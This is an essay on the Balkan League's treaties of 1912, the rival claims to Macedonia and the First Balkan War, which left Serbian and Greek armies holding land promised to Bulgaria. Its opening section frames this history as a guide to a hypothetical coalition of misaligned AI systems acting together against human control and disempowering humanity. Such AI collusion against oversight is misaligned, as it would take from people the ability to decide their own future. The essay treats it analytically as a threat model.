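# The Balkan League's war over its spoils, 1912–1913, and what it suggests about a victorious coalition of AI systems

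## What was the Balkan League, and why did rivals join it?

The Balkan League was an alliance that Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed in 1912 against the Ottoman Empire, which still ruled a broad band of south-eastern Europe. The allies never signed a common charter and relied on separate treaties between pairs of states. The historian Richard Hall calls the League a "loose confederation" in *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Montenegro opened the First Balkan War on 8 October 1912, and nine days later the Ottomans declared war on the whole League. By early December the Ottomans' only remaining territory in Europe was three besieged towns, the Gallipoli peninsula and the approaches to Constantinople. The Treaty of London ended the war on 30 May 1913. The Second Balkan War began on the night of 29–30 June, when Bulgarian troops attacked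 the Serbs and Greeks in Macedonia, a region that all three states claimed in whole or part. Within weeks Bulgaria was also at war with Montenegro, Romania and the Ottomans. It lost, and under the Treaty of Bucharest of 10 August it had to leave most of Macedonia to Serbia and Greece.

The war of 1913 is relevant to AI because allies whose only shared interest is a common opponent may fight each other once they have beaten it. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users do not share. Several misaligned AIs with different goals might form an AI coalition, acting together against human control. If the coalition won, humans would be disempowered, meaning they would lose the ability to decide their own future or to resist those who decide it. The coalition's members might then be in roughly the same position as Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece in the spring of 1913.

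Dates here are in the Gregorian calendar (new style). Balkan documents of the time often use the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind, or give both dates. Ivan Gueshoff, the Bulgarian prime minister who led the negotiations for the alliance, dates his own appointment to "11/24 March 1911" in his memoir, *L'Alliance balkanique*. Some accounts date the Serbo-Bulgarian treaty of 13 March 1912 to 29 February.

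### Macedonia and its claimants

Macedonia was the Ottoman region between the Šar mountains, the Rhodopes, the Aegean and Lake Ohrid. Nobody knew how many people of each nationality lived there, because the Ottoman government classified its subjects by religion. In *The Balkan Wars*, Schurman (1914), an American who watched the wars at close range, put the number of Muslims at about 800,000, nearly a third of the population. Dividing the Christians by nationality required a definition of nationality, and writers on each side used different ones.

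| Group | Bulgarian count (Kantchev, 1900) | Serbian count (Gopčević, 1889) | Greek count (Delyani, 1904, without Kosovo province) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarians | 1,181,336 | 57,600 | 332,162 |
| Serbs | 700 | 2,048,320 | none listed |
| Greeks | 228,702 | 201,140 | 652,795 |
| Turks | 499,204 | 231,400 | 634,017 |
| Albanians | 128,711 | 165,620 | none listed |
| Total, with smaller groups | 2,258,224 | 2,870,620 | 1,724,818 |

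The million Bulgarians in the first column and the two million Serbs in the second must have been largely the same Slav-speaking villagers. Serbian scholars classified people by dialect and custom, and Greek scholars by the reach of Greek culture. Kantchev paid more attention to what people called themselves. Milovan Milovanović, Serbia's foreign minister from 1908, thought classifying them was hopeless and compared it to looking for the point where one colour ends and a similar one begins. Djordjević (2014) quotes the remark from Milovanović's papers in *Pašić and Milovanović in the Negotiations for the Conclusion of the Balkan Alliance of 1912*.

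In practice, church allegiance largely determined which nation Macedonians were counted in. For centuries, Schurman explains, the sultans had assigned all their Christian subjects to a single "Greek" community under the patriarch of Constantinople. Greek clergy ran the churches and schools, and the patriarch's jurisdiction covered marriage, divorce and inheritance. In 1870 the sultan allowed a separate Bulgarian church, the exarchate, with fifteen dioceses. Other dioceses could join if two-thirds of their Christian inhabitants voted for it. The patriarch promptly excommunicated the head of the new church. From then on, a Macedonian village that chose a priest was also choosing a nation, and some families split, with one brother a "Greek" and another a "Bulgarian".

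Around 1896 the exarchate had 843 schools in Macedonia with some 31,700 pupils, while Serbia had 77 with fewer than 2,900. These figures give the Bulgarian count some support, though enrollment also depended on who had the money and teachers.

Each side could also point to a medieval empire. The Bulgarian tsar Simeon had ruled most of Macedonia in the tenth century, and the Serbian king Stephen Dushan had himself crowned emperor of the Greeks and Serbs at Skopje in 1346. Greeks looked back to Byzantium, which both rulers had fought.

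Bulgarians cared most about a more recent map, the one drawn by the Treaty of San Stefano in 1878. Russia had gone to war with the Ottomans after they crushed a Bulgarian revolt in 1876 with great cruelty, and it dictated the treaty after advancing almost to Constantinople. The treaty created a Bulgaria that stretched from the Danube to the Aegean and from the Black Sea to the Albanian mountains, including nearly all of Macedonia but not the port of Salonika. The other great powers feared that such a large state would be a Russian dependency. Within months, at the Congress of Berlin, they cut Bulgaria back to the land between the Danube and the Balkan range, made the country south of the range a separate province called Eastern Rumelia, and returned Macedonia to the sultan. Bulgaria had held its ideal borders only on paper, and its governments spent the next three decades trying to get them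 back.

Rubacha argues in *Last Act of Political Cooperation of Slavs on the Balkans* that the Berlin settlement sharpened the rivalry among the Balkan states but also gave them a reason to combine, because it left so much land in Ottoman hands. For thirty years the rivalry was stronger. When Bulgaria united with Eastern Rumelia in 1885, Serbia, unwilling to see its neighbour grow, attacked and lost. Austria-Hungary contributed to the rivalry. It had occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina, where many Serbs lived, and in a secret treaty of 1881 it encouraged Serbia's King Milan to look for land to the south instead, in Macedonia.

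The contest then moved into Macedonia. From 1893 a local revolutionary society, the Internal Organization, prepared a rising under the slogan "Macedonia for the Macedonians". Societies in Bulgaria and Greece sent in armed bands, and Serbian bands followed. The bands fought the Ottomans and each other, and they fought over villages whose allegiance was in doubt. The Organization rose in the summer of 1903, and the Ottoman army put the rising down. Schurman reports more than 8,000 houses destroyed in one district, and 60,000 peasants homeless at the start of winter. A British government paper put political murders in Macedonia at about a hundred a month by early 1904. The men who became allies in 1912 had paid for some of those murders.

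### What each ally wanted

Bulgaria, with 4.3 million people, was the largest of the four and had the largest army. Its public did not want to share Macedonia. Kochovski (1996), a Bulgarian officer who argues his country's side throughout *The Balkan Crisis 1912-1913*, writes that most Bulgarians would have preferred a whole Macedonia with self-government under the sultan to a free but divided one. He likens Macedonia to the child before King Solomon, whom the true mother would sooner give up whole than see cut in two. Milovanović saw self-interest in this preference. He expected an autonomous Macedonia to follow Eastern Rumelia, which became part of Bulgaria seven years after it was made a self-governing Ottoman province. The two explanations can both be right, since the Internal Organization included people who sincerely wanted a Macedonia of their own, and Bulgarian governments hoped to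 benefit from their work.

Gueshoff broke with this tradition and accepted partition. According to Kochovski, he meant to give up one-eighth of Macedonia to win the other seven-eighths, and to trade Skopje for Adrianople, the fortress city in Thrace to the east. Stoyan Daneff, who presided over the Bulgarian parliament, defended the change by complaining that his countrymen had been "mesmerized by Macedonia" for thirty years. Gueshoff, one of the League's founders, also believed that it would last, as a "seventh European power" beside the existing six.

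Serbia had no coast. It chiefly feared Austria-Hungary, which bordered it on two sides and could cut off its trade, and Milovanović mainly wanted a port on the Adriatic, reached through what is now northern Albania. He wanted land in Macedonia largely to protect the route to the sea, and he kept reducing his demands to get an agreement. In 1909 he called Skopje, Veles, Prilep and Ohrid indispensable, but by the end of the talks he had given up the last three. He described the choice as being in Skopje with Bulgaria or in Salonika with Austria-Hungary.

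His colleague and rival Nikola Pašić also wanted the alliance, but disagreed about what Serbia should concede for it. Pašić saw it as a way to expand into Macedonia, and no gain on the Adriatic would have made up for losses in Macedonia in his eyes. Djordjević describes him as a man who would haggle over the last village as he would over a capital city. If Serbia had to accept a bad frontier, Pašić preferred that the Russian tsar impose it, so that no Serbian government would have agreed to it freely. His views mattered later because Milovanović died in the summer of 1912 and Pašić led Serbia through both wars.

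Greece, a country of 2.6 million people, hoped to unite the Greeks who lived under Ottoman rule around the Aegean and as far as Constantinople, an ambition known as the "Great Idea". Its prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, had expected a war with the Ottomans no earlier than 1914. In the autumn of 1912 Bulgaria and Serbia gave him three days' notice of their mobilisation and invited him to join. As Schurman reconstructs his reasoning, staying out was the worst choice whoever won. A victorious Ottoman Empire would be a more dangerous neighbour, and victorious Slavs would take Macedonia for themselves. Greece could not fight alone, so it needed allies. Venizelos explained his decision to the Greek parliament only on 4 July 1913, when the second war had begun and his opponents were accusing him of having sacrificed Greek interests to Bulgaria, so the choice may have seemed less clear in 1912.

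The other allies needed Greece for its navy. The Ottomans had large reserves in Asia, and the quickest way to bring them to Macedonia was by sea. The Greek envoy in Sofia estimated that his country's fleet could keep 400,000 Ottoman soldiers from landing, twice as many men as he promised for the army.

Montenegro, a mountain kingdom of 250,000 people, had more modest aims. It wanted the town of Scutari in northern Albania and part of the strip of Ottoman land that separated it from Serbia, and it had no claim in Macedonia.

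### What overcame the rivalry

The Ottomans were a common enemy throughout this period, but for twenty years that was not enough to unite the Balkan states. Kochovski lists the failed attempts, all of which ran into disagreement over partition or distrust of the partner, and usually both. In 1891 the Greek statesman Trikoupis proposed that the Balkan states agree on their future frontiers and then drive the Ottomans out, but the king of Serbia was close to Vienna and the Bulgarian premier to Constantinople, and the talks produced only courtesies. The Greek government revived the plan in 1897, but the Bulgarians found it safer to bargain with the sultan for more churches and schools in Macedonia. In 1904 Serbia and Bulgaria agreed in principle that Serbia should have "Old Serbia", but the next day the Serbian side defined Old Serbia to include all of Macedonia. After three days of argument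 they settled for a vague defensive pact, which soon leaked. In 1908 Bulgaria declared full independence from the Ottomans without consulting Serbia, which then considered the pact dead.

Two events in 1908 made the Balkan states more willing to work together. In July the Young Turks, a movement of officers and reformers, forced the sultan to restore the constitution and promised equal rights to all his subjects. The bands briefly came down from the hills. But the empire's neighbours feared that a revived Ottoman state might keep Macedonia for good, and according to 1914-1918-online, this threat was what first drove Balkan leaders to look past their rivalries. The new regime then gave Macedonia's Christians new grievances by banning political organisations based on nationality and settling Muslim refugees from Bosnia on land that Bulgarian tenants had farmed for generations.

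Falls suggests in *The Balkan Wars 1912-1913* that there might have been no war if the Ottomans had granted Macedonia its own administration. That is believable for Bulgaria, which had asked for autonomy all along, but less so for Serbia, whose foreign minister saw autonomy as the first step toward annexation by Bulgaria.

The second event came in October, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina. Serbia lost its hope of expanding westward and had good reason to think it might be next. According to the Bulgarian minister in Belgrade, Milovanović was fixated on an agreement with Bulgaria from then on. Russia had failed to prevent the annexation or to get anything in return, and it wanted a bloc of Balkan states under its patronage to stop Austria-Hungary from advancing further.

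Russian diplomats at first imagined that the Ottoman Empire, reformed by the Young Turks, could join the league. The Balkan governments did not believe in the reforms but were glad to have Russia as a sponsor. Russia was cautious in this role, urging Serbia and Bulgaria to agree but refusing to tell Bulgaria what to give up. When Pašić and Milovanović visited St Petersburg in March 1910, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, told them that San Stefano remained the basis of Russian policy in the Balkans, with some modification in Serbia's favour. He asked Milovanović to draft wording for this, found the draft too definite, and received a vaguer one the next day. Milovanović went home content, but Pašić cared more about the map of Serbian claims they had left with Izvolsky.

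Italy's attack on Ottoman Libya in September 1911 finally moved Bulgaria to act. The Ottomans were now fighting in Africa, and such a chance might not return. Kochovski judges that Bulgaria was too weak to beat the Ottomans by itself, and that neither its neighbours nor the great powers would have let it take Macedonia and Thrace alone. That autumn the Macedonian-born diplomat Dimiter Rizov brought to Belgrade the first Bulgarian offer to divide Macedonia. Pašić countered with a line much further south. By March 1912 the two governments had a treaty that set a frontier through Macedonia and left a zone they could not agree on to the tsar's arbitration. Bulgaria's treaty with Greece followed in May, and Montenegro had joined by September.

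Russia had wanted an alliance against Austria-Hungary, but of the four members only Serbia and, to a lesser degree, Montenegro had much reason to want that too. The only enemy all four shared was the Ottoman Empire, and they went to war with it after massacres at Kochana and Berane inflamed opinion in the summer of 1912, above all in Bulgaria.

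## What had the allies agreed about dividing the land?

Only one of the League's treaties, signed by Bulgaria and Serbia in Sofia on 13 March 1912, divided any land. W. Clayton Carpenter translated it for the American Journal of International Law as *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance* (1912). Its main text is a defensive pact. Each kingdom guaranteed the other's independence and territory, promised to defend it with all its forces if anyone attacked it, and agreed not to make peace alone. They would also fight together if a great power tried to occupy Ottoman land in the Balkans, even temporarily, and either kingdom saw its vital interests at stake. They had Austria-Hungary in mind. The pact ran to the end of 1920, or longer if a war was still under way.

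The two governments put their plans for Macedonia and for attacking the Ottomans in a secret appendix. Under its first article, either ally could propose war if disorder in the Ottoman Empire endangered its interests. If the other disagreed, both would ask Russia, whose opinion would bind them. If Russia gave no opinion, the ally that wanted war could start it alone. The other then had to mobilise, remain neutral but friendly towards its ally, and join the war on its ally's side if a third state helped the Ottomans.

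### The line from Mount Golem to Lake Ohrid

Under Article 2 of the appendix, the allies would first hold their joint conquests in common, as a "condominium", and then divide them within three months of the peace. Serbia recognised Bulgaria's right to the land east of the Rhodopes and the river Struma, mainly Thrace. Bulgaria recognised Serbia's right to the land north and west of the Šar range. That included Kosovo and, though the article does not name it, the part of northern Albania through which Serbia hoped to reach the sea.

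Macedonia lay between these two shares. The allies' first option was to make it a separate autonomous province. They would divide it only if both concluded that autonomy was impossible, and they described the frontier for that case almost village by village.

The line starts at Mount Golem, just north of Kriva Palanka in the north-eastern corner of what is now North Macedonia. It runs south-west, with Kriva Palanka and Kratovo on the Bulgarian side, and crosses the river Vardar between Skopje and Veles. It then follows the ridges north-west of Prilep and Krushevo to the northern end of Lake Ohrid, leaving the lakeside towns of Struga and Ohrid to Bulgaria.

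Serbia promised unconditionally to claim nothing beyond this line. The land beyond it, which included Veles, Prilep, Monastir and Ohrid, was the uncontested zone and made up by far the larger part of Macedonia. Bulgaria promised only to accept the line as its frontier if the Russian tsar, as final arbitrator, decided in favour of it. The tsar could also choose another line "within the above indicated limits". The land between the Šar mountains and the line, which included Skopje, Kumanovo and Kichevo, was therefore the contested zone. At best, Serbia would get all of this zone, but the tsar could instead give some or all of it to Bulgaria.

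Article 4 of the appendix also made Russia the final judge of any dispute about the meaning or execution of the treaty, the appendix or the military convention. Either ally could declare that direct talks had failed and submit the dispute to Russia.

### Four months of bargaining

Both sides constantly consulted Nekljudov, Russia's minister in Sofia, who was surprised that they agreed at all. In *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917* (1920), he recalls that the talks soon narrowed to the frontier, which took four months to settle. The negotiators first fixed the two ends of the line. They could not send surveyors to the ground between them without alarming the Ottomans, so they worked from the maps of three general staffs and argued over every hill, village and stream. Each side wanted the line to bulge into the other's share, and the result was remarkably straight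 for such mountainous country. Nekljudov compares this to two equal forces pushing in opposite directions.

The drafts that Gueshoff printed in *L'Alliance balkanique* show how the contested zone came about. In October 1911 he and his envoys were ready to give Serbia the whole Ottoman district of Skopje, which then included Veles, and he notes that nobody on his side was yet thinking of arbitration. Serbia asked for much more in its first draft. It wanted the tsar to divide everything south of the Šar mountains, including the provinces of Monastir and Salonika, and it left out autonomy altogether. When Gueshoff objected, the Serbian minister in Sofia, Miroslav Spalajković, proposed three zones on 7 November, one certainly Serbian, one certainly Bulgarian, and one in the middle for the tsar to arbitrate.

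Gueshoff refused to accept a zone that was Serbian from the start. He sent two diplomats, Rizov and Dimitri Stancioff, to Paris, where Milovanović was accompanying his king on a state visit. They told Milovanović that their government would cede nothing outright and could only submit land to the tsar for arbitration. Rizov, an old friend, swore on his country and his honour that Serbia would never find a better-disposed government in Sofia. By the end of December Milovanović had accepted autonomy as the first option and merged the Serbian zone with the disputed one. The two sides then had to shrink the merged zone. Gueshoff conceded the Serbian line west of the Vardar, and Milovanović gave up Kratovo and Kriva Palanka east of it. After a last quarrel, Serbia also gave up Struga, a week before the signing.

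Both governments had a domestic reason for bringing in the tsar. Rizov said openly that they needed his award as protection against their own public opinion. Milovanović had made the same point to Gueshoff on a train in October. He argued that if they drew no line yet, nobody could accuse Gueshoff of having partitioned Macedonia in advance. He also expected that once the Bulgarians saw they had most of the territory, they would not rebel over the small corner that the tsar gave to Serbia.

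### Belgrade: a line or a judge

Milovanović and Pašić both reversed their views on this question. At first, Djordjević shows, Milovanović wanted to let the tsar decide how to divide all of Macedonia. He expected Russia to favour Serbia because he thought it owed Serbia something after failing it over Bosnia. But he also worried that without an agreed frontier, each ally might rush to occupy the disputed land in a war instead of using its whole strength against the Ottomans. Few people in Belgrade then thought that their army would get there before the Bulgarians. When Gueshoff refused unlimited arbitration, Milovanović settled for a definite line and came to regard the tsar's part as a formality.

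Pašić first sought a definite line far to the south, along the river Bregalnica. When he saw that he could not get it, he turned to unlimited arbitration, which would leave the tsar with the blame.

Milovanović and Pašić clashed in late December 1911, when Milovanović called party leaders and officers together so that they would share responsibility for giving up Kratovo and Kriva Palanka. He told them that Serbia could not face Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria at once, and that Bulgaria might seek an agreement with Vienna if it could not get one with Belgrade. According to Dymarski (2014), in *The Macedonian Question*, he also thought that the population of both towns was mainly Bulgarian. Pašić answered that the towns were Serbian, that he would bet his life on winning them, and that he could not consent to the "amputation" of the Serbian nation. He argued that Serbia should wait rather than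 cede Kriva Palanka, and that it could seek an understanding with the Albanians if the Bulgarians would not come to terms. General Stepa Stepanović cared less about the towns than about Ovche Polje, a plain east of the Vardar that the general staff considered vital. Most of the politicians avoided taking sides in front of Pašić.

Milovanović went straight from the meeting to the Russian minister in Belgrade, Nikolai Hartwig, got his support, and sent the concession to Sofia. From then on he negotiated without consulting Pašić. Pašić could probably have forced him from office, but that would have split their party and angered Russia, so he let the treaty go through and distanced himself from it.

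Milovanović had some unlikely support from Unification or Death, the secret nationalist society also called the Black Hand. Major Dragutin Dimitrijević, a member known as Apis, was one of the two officers who drew the proposed frontier for him. The society's members cared about beating the Ottomans and reaching the Adriatic. They did not think Bulgaria's share was worth a quarrel, because they expected Serbs and Bulgarians to end up in one state anyway.

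Few other Serbian nationalists were so relaxed. Crown Prince Aleksandar objected when he learned where the line ran, and so did Stojan Novaković, a former prime minister who had not heard of the alliance until just before the war. Pašić, who now had to carry out the treaty, had thought it a bad deal from the start.

### Sofia: what Gueshoff thought he had

Gueshoff had some reason to be pleased. He had got back Veles, which Rizov called the first town where the Bulgarian nation had awoken. Struga mattered too, as the birthplace of the Miladinov brothers, heroes of that awakening, and Rizov had said that no Bulgarian would dare to give it up. On paper Gueshoff had ceded nothing in Macedonia, since even Skopje was still the tsar's to award. He had also kept autonomy as the first option, and his envoys had insisted that no Bulgarian government could sign without it.

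The Serbs probably did not take the autonomy clause seriously. In a summary of February 1912 that Dymarski describes, Milovanović listed autonomy among the ideas Bulgaria had dropped, although the clause was still in the text a few weeks later. Gueshoff believed he had kept autonomy, the solution most Bulgarians wanted, while Milovanović believed he had got Bulgaria to abandon it.

Gueshoff also trusted Russia as arbitrator. Russia had promised in a secret convention of 1902 to protect Bulgaria's territory with all its forces, and it seemed natural to him that it should also judge disputes with Serbia. He was also afraid to delay. Russia's ambassador in Constantinople was negotiating with the Ottomans that winter, and the Russian military attaché in Sofia, Colonel Romanovsky, had warned that Russia would act according to its own interests if Bulgaria and Serbia did not finish their negotiations.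 Gueshoff's colleagues concluded that only a treaty with Serbia could keep Russia from settling with the Ottomans at Bulgaria's expense.

In a 1913 memorandum for the tsar, the Bulgarian government wrote that it would have called off the joint enterprise if Serbia had made even the smallest claim to the uncontested zone in time. The government was arguing its case, and Bulgaria might well have fought in 1912 anyway. But the Bulgarians had clearly come to regard getting the uncontested zone as their condition for agreeing to the war, and everything north-west of it as open to bargaining.

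### Soldiers and trophies

The main treaty required a military convention, which was to have the same force as the treaty itself. The two governments signed it on 12 May 1912, or 29 April in the old style, the date in Gueshoff's copy, though it is often misdated. *The Formation of the Balkan Alliance of 1912* (1918), a section of Anderson and Hershey's American diplomatic handbook, gives the same date. Carpenter's translation has 19 June, but that is the old-style date of a separate agreement that the two chiefs of staff signed at Varna to carry out the convention. A May signing also fits the treaty's timetable, which allowed about ten weeks for the work.

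Bulgaria promised to field at least 200,000 men and Serbia at least 150,000. Bulgaria would send 200,000 men to help Serbia if Austria-Hungary attacked it, and Serbia would send 100,000 to help Bulgaria if Romania attacked. Milovanović had conceded land in Macedonia in exchange for the larger Bulgarian promise, but Pašić doubted that King Ferdinand would ever keep it.

In a joint war against the Ottomans, each ally was to send at least 100,000 men to the Vardar valley, which runs through the middle of Macedonia, "if no other arrangement is made by special agreement". The general staffs soon agreed on a different plan. If the original rule had stood, the two armies would have conquered Macedonia side by side, with the same minimum number of troops.

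The convention was more precise about captured flags and guns. They belonged to the army that took them, but when both armies fought in the same battle, the two would share them in proportion to the number of soldiers from each who had fought.

### Greece and Montenegro

Greece's treaty with Bulgaria, which Gueshoff and the Greek minister Dimitrios Panas signed on 29 May 1912, set no frontier. It was a three-year defensive alliance. Each state promised to help the other if the Ottomans attacked it or systematically violated its rights, and both promised to work for the rights of Greeks and Bulgarians inside the empire. If the Ottomans went to war because Greece had admitted deputies from Crete to its parliament, Bulgaria only had to remain benevolently neutral.

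Autonomy was again the hardest point in the talks. Gueshoff asked Greece to promise not to oppose a self-governing Macedonia, and Panas refused. Gueshoff then proposed a reference to the rights of Christians "deriving from treaties". He had in mind Article 23 of the Treaty of Berlin, under which the sultan had promised reforms in his European provinces. Panas saw this as an indirect way to secure autonomy. The Greek government stayed silent for some time, then accepted the phrase, which each government could interpret as it liked.

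Gueshoff attributes the missing frontier to lack of time. Anderson and Hershey report that Venizelos had wanted to include territory, but that the negotiators left it out because both Greece and Bulgaria wanted Salonika. These explanations are compatible, because a frontier with Serbia had taken four months even though Serbia gave up most of what it asked for, and neither Greece nor Bulgaria would have given up Salonika.

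Greece and Bulgaria agreed on a military convention only on 5 October, three days before the war began. Greece promised at least 120,000 men and a fleet to control the Aegean, and Bulgaria promised at least 300,000 men. Bulgaria was to attack the Ottoman armies in Macedonia with a large part of its forces, but if Serbia joined the war, Bulgaria could send its whole army to Thrace instead, provided that 120,000 Serbs fought in Macedonia. Serbia was by then certain to join, so Bulgaria had secured the right to keep its army out of Macedonia, the region it most wanted, and had promised Greece that Serbia, a rival claimant, would have a large force there.

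Bulgaria had only an oral agreement with Montenegro. Rizov arranged a first meeting in Vienna in June 1912, in the Hofburg palace, where the Montenegrin king and his ministers were staying as guests of the Austrian emperor. Anderson and Hershey date the meeting to April, but Gueshoff, who gives the June date, took part in the planning and is the better witness. In late August the Bulgarian minister to Montenegro returned to his post with authority to conclude the agreement. Gueshoff declines to give the terms, which were still secret when he wrote. Anderson and Hershey say that Bulgaria promised money if war broke out, and that Serbia and Montenegro took longer to agree because their ruling families suspected each other of intrigue. The vagueness of Bulgaria's agreement with Montenegro mattered less because the two countries' claims did not overlap.

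### What the treaties left out

None of these agreements linked land to effort. Bulgaria and Serbia had promised minimum forces, but they had not said what would happen if one of them sent more than it had promised, or fewer men to Macedonia than the other expected. They had agreed to share captured guns according to the number of troops each had engaged, but they had no such rule for towns. Bulgaria had left one out deliberately, since Gueshoff had bargained for land on the basis of nationality and history and would hardly have agreed to divide it by troop numbers. But this meant that Serbian soldiers who took a town in the uncontested zone would have to hand it over to Bulgaria under a secret agreement they had never seen.

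Bulgaria and Serbia also did not say how they would hold their conquests "in common" until the division. The appendix does not provide for joint garrisons, a joint administration, or the withdrawal of troops from the other ally's share. In practice, whichever army had reached a place would hold it until the end of the war and for up to three months after the peace.

The treaty did not secure Serbia's route to the sea either. Bulgaria had recognised Serbia's right to the land beyond the Šar mountains and had to help if Austria-Hungary attacked. But the great powers might jointly order Serbia off the coast without attacking, and the treaty offered no compensation for that. Serbia would then lose the port for which Milovanović had made concessions in Macedonia, but still owe Bulgaria those concessions. Bulgaria took this position in its 1913 memorandum, arguing that the allies had never undertaken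 to hold the Adriatic shore whatever the consequences, so losing it did not change what they owed each other.

No agreement covered land that Greece conquered. In the appendix to its treaty with Bulgaria, Serbia gave up its claims beyond the line all the way down to the Aegean, but Greece was not a party to that treaty. Greece had promised Bulgaria nothing about land, and their own treaty named no arbitrator, so Bulgaria would have no agreed way to contest Salonika if a Greek army got there first.

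The tsar, the judge named in the Serbian treaty, had interests of his own. Nekljudov believed that Russian diplomacy aimed to avoid any conflict in the Near East. The tsar welcomed the treaty when Daneff brought it to him in the Crimea in May 1912, but his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned Daneff against going to war and told him that Adrianople had lain outside the Bulgaria of San Stefano. Russia also needed both Bulgaria and Serbia for its barrier against Austria-Hungary. An award on Macedonia would please one ally and push the other towards Vienna, so Russia had good reason to delay it. Milovanović expected the tsar to repay a debt to Serbia, while Gueshoff expected him to act as Bulgaria's protector.

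It was unclear how much of Macedonia the tsar could award. If his powers came from Article 2, he could divide only the contested zone, which is how Gueshoff read the treaty in 1913. But under Article 4, Russia made the final decision on every dispute about how to carry out the treaty, and a Serbian government that wanted land beyond the line could try to present its claim as such a dispute.

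## How did the war against the Ottomans upset the agreed division?

People outside the Balkans generally expected the Ottomans to win, as Schurman recalls, and Austria-Hungary had based its diplomacy on that expectation. On 8 October 1912, the day Montenegro went to war, Austria-Hungary and Russia announced that the great powers would allow no change of borders in Ottoman Europe, whatever the outcome. Within six weeks the allies had overrun almost all of that territory.

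The fighting left some armies outside the land their governments were supposed to receive. Bulgaria fought mainly in Thrace, while Serbia and Greece occupied most of Macedonia. The great powers then took away the Adriatic coast, which Serbia had wanted most. By the spring of 1913, Serbia was governing towns it had promised never to claim. Bulgaria had a treaty right to those towns, but its army had never reached them.

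### The plan for the Vardar

Bulgaria and Serbia had each promised at least 100,000 men for the Vardar valley. Their chiefs of staff, Ivan Fichev and Radomir Putnik, worked out a plan at Varna on 2 July. The plan, published with the *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance*, covers the case where the main Ottoman army gathered around Skopje and Veles. Two Serbian divisions would cross the mountains to Skopje, and five more would march on Kumanovo. Three Bulgarian divisions would come from Kyustendil in the east and strike the Ottoman flank and rear. Serbia would hold chief command on this front if its main army was there and outnumbered the Bulgarians.

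The generals also agreed that troops could move between the Vardar and the Maritsa, the river that runs past Adrianople in Thrace, if one front needed them and the other could spare them. The *Report of the Balkan Commission*, an international inquiry published by the Carnegie Endowment in 1914, records that Bulgaria asked on 5 September to use its entire army in Thrace, and that the Serbs objected. On 28 September the two staffs agreed that Bulgaria would leave a single division near Kyustendil. Bulgaria could withdraw that division too, leaving only some territorial battalions, once the Serbs had pushed the Ottomans back from Skopje, Veles and Shtip. The allies mobilised on 30 September.

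Concentrating Bulgarian troops in Thrace instead of Macedonia made military sense, because the road to Constantinople ran through Thrace and Ottoman reinforcements from Asia would arrive there first. But it left Bulgaria, the ally with the largest claim to Macedonia, with hardly any soldiers in Macedonia.

### Thrace

Bulgaria put nearly 350,000 men into Thrace against about 115,000 Ottomans. It had this advantage partly because the Ottomans did not know about the secret treaty. They assumed that Bulgaria would send its army where it wanted land, so they expected most of the Bulgarians to be in Macedonia beside the Serbs, with only three divisions east of Adrianople.

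One Bulgarian army surrounded Adrianople. Two others won at Kirk Kilisse in the first week and then at Lule Burgas, which 1914-1918-online calls the largest battle in Europe between the Franco-German War and the First World War. The Ottomans fell back to the Chataldzha lines, their last defences, about 40 kilometres from Constantinople. The Bulgarians were exhausted and an epidemic was spreading through their ranks, but they attacked the lines on 17 November. The assault failed, and both sides dug trenches.

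Serbia had already recognised Bulgaria's right to Thrace, so these victories won Bulgaria nothing that its allies disputed. Kochovski writes that the advance on Constantinople aroused strong suspicion among the powers and gradually lost Bulgaria the support of Russia, which it was relying on to arbitrate the dispute over Macedonia.

### Macedonia and Salonika

On 23 October the Serbs broke the main Ottoman force in Macedonia at Kumanovo, in the decisive battle their general staff had expected further south, on the plain of Ovche Polje. After that they met less and less resistance. Some columns went through Kosovo and across Albania, and had reached the Adriatic by December. Others followed the retreating Ottomans south through Macedonia and over the treaty line. No Bulgarian army was on the other side to take up the pursuit, so stopping at the line would have given the Ottomans time to recover.

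By late November the Serbs held Veles, Prilep, Monastir and Ohrid, all in the uncontested zone. The one Bulgarian division in the area was nominally part of General Stepanović's Serbian army, but from the start of the war it obeyed only the Bulgarian high command.

Greece contributed most at sea. Its navy occupied the Ottoman islands in the Aegean and stopped the Ottomans from shipping troops from Anatolia to the Balkans. The reinforcements had to go overland, and most of those meant for Macedonia never arrived.

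The Greek army did better than Bulgaria expected. It had lost badly to the Ottomans in 1897, and the Bulgarians did not rate it highly. According to the *Report of the Balkan Commission*, this was one reason they had signed a treaty with Greece that set no frontier. They preferred to let the war decide the frontier, and secretly intended to reach Salonika first. But the main Greek army, about 100,000 men under Crown Prince Constantine, entered the city on 8 November, just ahead of the Bulgarians.

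A smaller Greek force besieged Janina, in the west. The Montenegrins moved into the Sanjak of Novi Pazar, the strip of land between Montenegro and Serbia, and besieged Scutari.

According to a rough outline in NEO Magazine's *Balkans*, the war left Bulgaria with western Thrace, most of eastern Macedonia, and eastern Thrace apart from Constantinople and Gallipoli, and Serbia with Kosovo and nearly all of what is now North Macedonia. The table compares control of the main areas with the 1912 agreements, assuming that the allies divided Macedonia instead of making it autonomous.

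| Area | Who was to have it | Who held it in spring 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrace | Bulgaria | Bulgaria, up to the Chataldzha lines |
| Eastern Macedonia, including Shtip | Bulgaria | Mostly Bulgaria |
| Veles, Prilep, Monastir, Ohrid | Bulgaria | Serbia |
| Contested zone, including Skopje and Kumanovo | The tsar was to decide | Serbia |
| Salonika and its surroundings | Serbia had renounced it; Bulgaria and Greece had agreed nothing | Greece |
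| Kosovo | Serbia | Mostly Serbia |
| Northern Albania | Serbia, as far as Bulgaria was concerned | Serbian and Montenegrin troops, until the powers made them leave |

### The occupation

Despite the promise of common rule, each army governed the places it had taken. Macedonian revolutionaries had urged the population to greet the allied soldiers with flowers, and many people did. Serbian soldiers expected to find fellow Serbs, and Greek soldiers expected to find fellow Greeks. When they met villagers who spoke something else and called themselves Bulgarians, they blamed the teachers and priests.

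The *Report of the Balkan Commission* describes how troops then closed Bulgarian schools and used the buildings as quarters. Teachers had to teach in Serbian or Greek or lose their posts, and priests had to accept Serbian or Greek bishops. The Greek authorities in Salonika banned a Bulgarian newspaper after it asked whether this was a war of liberation or of conquest. Near Kumanovo, a Serbian official sent a Bulgarian priest a declaration for him and his parishioners to sign, stating that they had always been Serbs and had called themselves Bulgarians only out of fear of Bulgarian bands. The official wanted twenty signatures from each village. The priest fled to Shtip, where the Bulgarians were in charge.

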